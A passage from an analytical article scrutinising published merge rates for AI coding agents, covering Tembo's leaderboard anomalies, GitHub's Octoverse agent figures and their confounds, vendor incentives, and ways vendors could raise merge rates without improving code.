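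Anyone can use GitHub's search to test whether Tembo's 93% figure covers all of Devin's public pull requests. Devin's bot account reliably identifies its pull requests, so the search can count those opened by 14 August 2025 and how many of them have been merged. Maintainers have had more time to merge them, so today's rate should be at least as high as it was on that date, apart from the effect of deleted repositories. If today's rate is far below 93%, Tembo can't have based its figure on all of Devin's public pull requests. The same search works for shorter periods.

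Private repositories are much harder to rule out. Tembo might have had data from its customers, and companies may well merge more of what they ask an agent to write. But even if Devin's private merge rate was 100% and its public rate was 74%, about 73% of the pull requests in Tembo's count would need to be private to produce 93% (calculated here).

The remaining possibility is a mistake in the data. A later copy of the leaderboard makes this more likely.

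### Six agents at exactly 70%

By 28 September 2025, every agent on Tembo's leaderboard had the same merge rate:

| Agent | Total | Merged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 12,500 | 8,750 | 70% |
| Cursor | 8,900 | 6,230 | 70% |
| Codex | 3,200 | 2,240 | 70% |
| Codegen | 2,400 | 1,680 | 70% |
| Devin | 1,800 | 1,260 | 70% |
| Tembo | 450 | 315 | 70% |

These look like placeholder values, the made-up numbers programmers use to fill a page while building or repairing it. All the totals are round, and the rates are exactly 70% before rounding. Even if every agent's pull requests had a 70% chance of merging, the odds of all six counts landing exactly on 70% would be about one in 60 billion. This is the report's own calculation, and it treats the pull requests as independent.

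The leaderboard's totals are also far too small. Three days later, Willison found 247,000 Copilot pull requests, about 20 times the leaderboard's count. By mid-October, LogicStar had counted more than two million for Codex, compared with Tembo's 3,200.

The most likely explanation is a technical fault, such as a page that shows sample data when it can't load the real counts. Tembo gained nothing obvious from a table in which its own agent tied with everyone else. The rates for Copilot and Cursor suggest that the August figures weren't placeholders, but the copy shows that false numbers could reach the public page unnoticed. Devin's 93% therefore needs confirmation from another source before anyone relies on it.

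A casual reader would have seen no sign of a problem on the page, which gave an update time to the minute and percentages that matched the merged counts divided by the totals. Yet a reader could have quoted Devin's merge rate from the same leaderboard as 93% in August and 70% six weeks later.

### GitHub's figures for agents and everyone else

The Octoverse figures are a much stronger piece of evidence. GitHub can count pull requests in private repositories, which no public dashboard can, and at this scale chance is irrelevant. @IT gives the share that was merged within two weeks:

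| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-started | 83% | 90% |
| No agent detected | about 86% | about 86% |

Between March and September, the merge rate for agent-started pull requests went from about three percentage points behind to about four points ahead. Better models may be part of the reason, but the number of these pull requests also grew about sixfold, so the March and September rates describe very different collections of work.

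If March's volume is a fair guide to February's, the 83% applies to about 18 million pull requests a month. Suppose the people behind those pull requests had the same volume and the same 83% merge rate in September. The overall rate would still reach 90% if the other 92 million or so pull requests had a merge rate of about 91% (calculated here). New uses of agents could therefore account for the whole rise, even if nothing had changed for existing users.

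Some of those new uses were probably in one-person projects. About 55% of all commits since June came from new repositories, according to @IT. Developers who pushed code during the year had been on GitHub for an average of 36 months, so these commits didn't necessarily come from beginners. But experienced developers also merge their own work when they start personal projects. As an invented example, suppose that agents have a two-week merge rate of 95% in one-person projects and 75% elsewhere. If one-person projects grew from 40% to 75% of agent-started pull requests, the overall rate would rise from 83% to 90%. That would be a large shift, but a sixfold increase could make it possible.

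Rojas points out that agent-started pull requests go through the same review and merge process as any other change, but in many projects one person merges changes without anyone else's approval. The two-week rates don't separate those merges from ones where a second person approved the code.

There is also little information about the tasks. Most agent-started pull requests changed several files, but that can still be easy work, such as renaming something throughout a project.

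The agents and the comparison group also worked in different kinds of projects. GitHub detected agent involvement in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, compared with 21–34% in Java, C# and C++. For example, if teams that use Java have more approval rules, the comparison group would contain more slow merges for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code.

A merge rate for "agents" in general can change because people switch products, and the mix of agents can shift within weeks. Claude Code's share of the six main agents' weekly pull requests in public repositories rose from about 63% in late August to about 76% in late October (calculated here from Amplifying's counts). These are rough estimates, and they don't cover the same months as GitHub's figures.

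### What detection and the deadline could change

GitHub's comparison group includes agents' work that GitHub missed. The effect on the comparison depends on how those hidden pull requests fared. Suppose they made up a fifth of the group in September:

| Merge rate of hidden agent pull requests | Merge rate of the rest of the group (calculated here) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 85% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 70% | 90% |

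If the hidden pull requests were merged at the same rate as the detected ones, removing them would widen the agents' lead by only one percentage point. The lead would disappear only if the hidden pull requests were rejected far more often than the detected ones.

Changes in detection could also have affected the trend. Cursor, for example, signed almost no commits before February 2026. If GitHub relies on these signatures, many pull requests from Cursor users would have been counted in the comparison group early in the year and in the agent group later. These developers were often present while the agent worked, so their pull requests may have been merged unusually often.

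The two-week deadline favours pull requests that are merged quickly. If people merged another 4% of the pull requests in the comparison group during the third and fourth weeks, but hardly any more of the agents', the gap would close under LinearB's 30-day limit. GitHub could easily check whether this happened.

The date when counting stops also affects the merge rate. Octoverse covers activity up to 30 September, but a pull request opened that day had until 14 October to meet the deadline. GitHub published on 28 October, so it could have waited for those merges. If it stopped counting merges on 30 September, the September rates would be too low.

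Figures for every month would also help, because two merge rates aren't enough to tell whether the rate rose steadily or jumped when new users arrived in June. The merge rates start in February, while the figures for agents' share of pull requests start in March. There is no sign that GitHub picked February because it was a bad month for agents.

The most informative comparison would use only repositories with agent pull requests in both months, and count only merges by someone other than the person who started the agent. GitHub has most of the data for this. A rise from 83% to 90% by that measure would be good evidence that maintainers found agents' work more acceptable. The published figures support only the claim that 90% of the agent-started pull requests GitHub detected in September 2026 were merged within two weeks, by a person or an automatic rule.

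A higher merge rate can also come with more unwanted work. When the rate was 83%, agents started about 18 million pull requests a month, and roughly 3 million of them were not merged within two weeks. When the rate reached 90%, agents started 110 million a month, and 11 million were not merged in that time. Anyone who has to read and close these pull requests may be worse off despite the higher rate.

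### Why companies publish merge rates

GitHub sells Copilot, so it benefits when customers believe that agents' code is worth merging. It released the Octoverse report on the day it launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses the AI models for each step of a coding task. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) explains that GitHub also began letting enterprise customers use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay for the AI credits they use. GitHub therefore earns more from these customers when agents do more work.

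However, the 90% covers every agent that GitHub could detect, including competitors' products, so it isn't a reason to buy Copilot. In public repositories, Copilot's own agent opens only a tiny share of all agent pull requests. Amplifying's merge rate for Copilot's agent is much lower, at 68.2%, although it leaves out private repositories.

Companies also have good reasons to publish merge rates. The number of pull requests an agent opens shows only how much code it produces, and reviewers already complain of having too much to read. A merge at least suggests that somebody wanted the change. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, told GitHub's conference that "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters", according to EconoTimes. By that standard, a merge rate is more relevant than a count of pull requests, though a merged change may still belong to a product nobody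 uses.

Customers also ask for the merge rate. LinearB, which sells software for tracking such measures, added the acceptance rate to its benchmark in 2026 because it considers the measure particularly relevant to AI-generated code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a target for merged pull requests per engineer. A vendor that can show a high merge rate is offering to help some customers meet a target they already have.

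A leaderboard also helps a small vendor such as Tembo get noticed, because people looking for figures on Copilot or Codex will find its little-known product in the same table. Tembo ranked itself third in August, ahead of Copilot and Cursor. Not putting itself first is a point in its favour, although third place is still good publicity.

### Raising the rate without improving the code

Vendors control much of what happens before a merge, from when the pull request opens to which tasks the product suggests. Some of the choices that would raise a merge rate are already common, usually for sensible reasons:

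| What affects the rate | Documented practice | What a vendor could do |
|---|---|---|
| When the pull request opens | Codex waits for a person's approval, and Copilot can now work on a branch first | Make private checking the default, so that discarded attempts never count |
| Size of each pull request | GitHub lets developers split a change into a stack of smaller ones | Have the agent split every task |
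| Type of task | Maintainers merge documentation more often than features | Suggest mostly documentation and routine maintenance |
| Who or what merges | Projects can switch on auto-merge | Encourage every new user to switch it on |
| What happens to ignored pull requests | Devin closes some of its own | Leave them open, outside the settled rate |

None of the documented practices shows that a vendor was trying to raise its merge rate. For example, letting a developer look at the code before opening a pull request saves reviewers' time, even though it also leaves out of the merge rate any code the developer rejects.

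Splitting large changes into smaller pull requests can raise the merge rate without increasing the number of completed changes. GitHub released stacked pull requests as a preview on 30 July 2026, and more than 264,000 people had used them by September, according to @IT. They make a large change easier to review by letting people read it in small steps. Suppose an agent makes ten large changes and maintainers merge six, for a rate of 60%. If the agent had split each change into five pull requests, maintainers might have merged all five for each of those six changes and four of the five for each of the other changes, refusing only the part they objected to. They would then have merged 46 of 50 pull requests, or 92%, but still only six complete changes.

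If a project uses auto-merge and doesn't require review, the merge rate measures little more than the share of pull requests that pass the project's tests. A vendor could then describe code as "merged into real projects" even though nobody had read it. The vendor would need its users to choose these project settings, but many people accept whatever a set-up guide recommends.

Devin closes ignored pull requests, which lowers its settled rate. If an agent has 60 pull requests merged and closes the 40 that were ignored, its settled rate is 60%. If it leaves 20 of those 40 open, the rate is 75%. Cognition could therefore improve Devin's position on LogicStar's dashboard by having it close fewer ignored pull requests, though this would leave maintainers slightly worse off.

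A vendor can also report a higher merge rate without changing its product, by choosing a favourable formula. On LogicStar's data, the makers of Cursor and Copilot could each truthfully claim a higher merge rate than the other, depending on the formula used.

A customer can avoid most of these problems during a trial by recording every task given to the agent and counting how many led to a change that a second person approved. Private retries, split changes and automatic merges would no longer improve the result. Easy tasks would still improve it, so the customer should choose the tasks before the trial starts, preferably from work the team already needs done.
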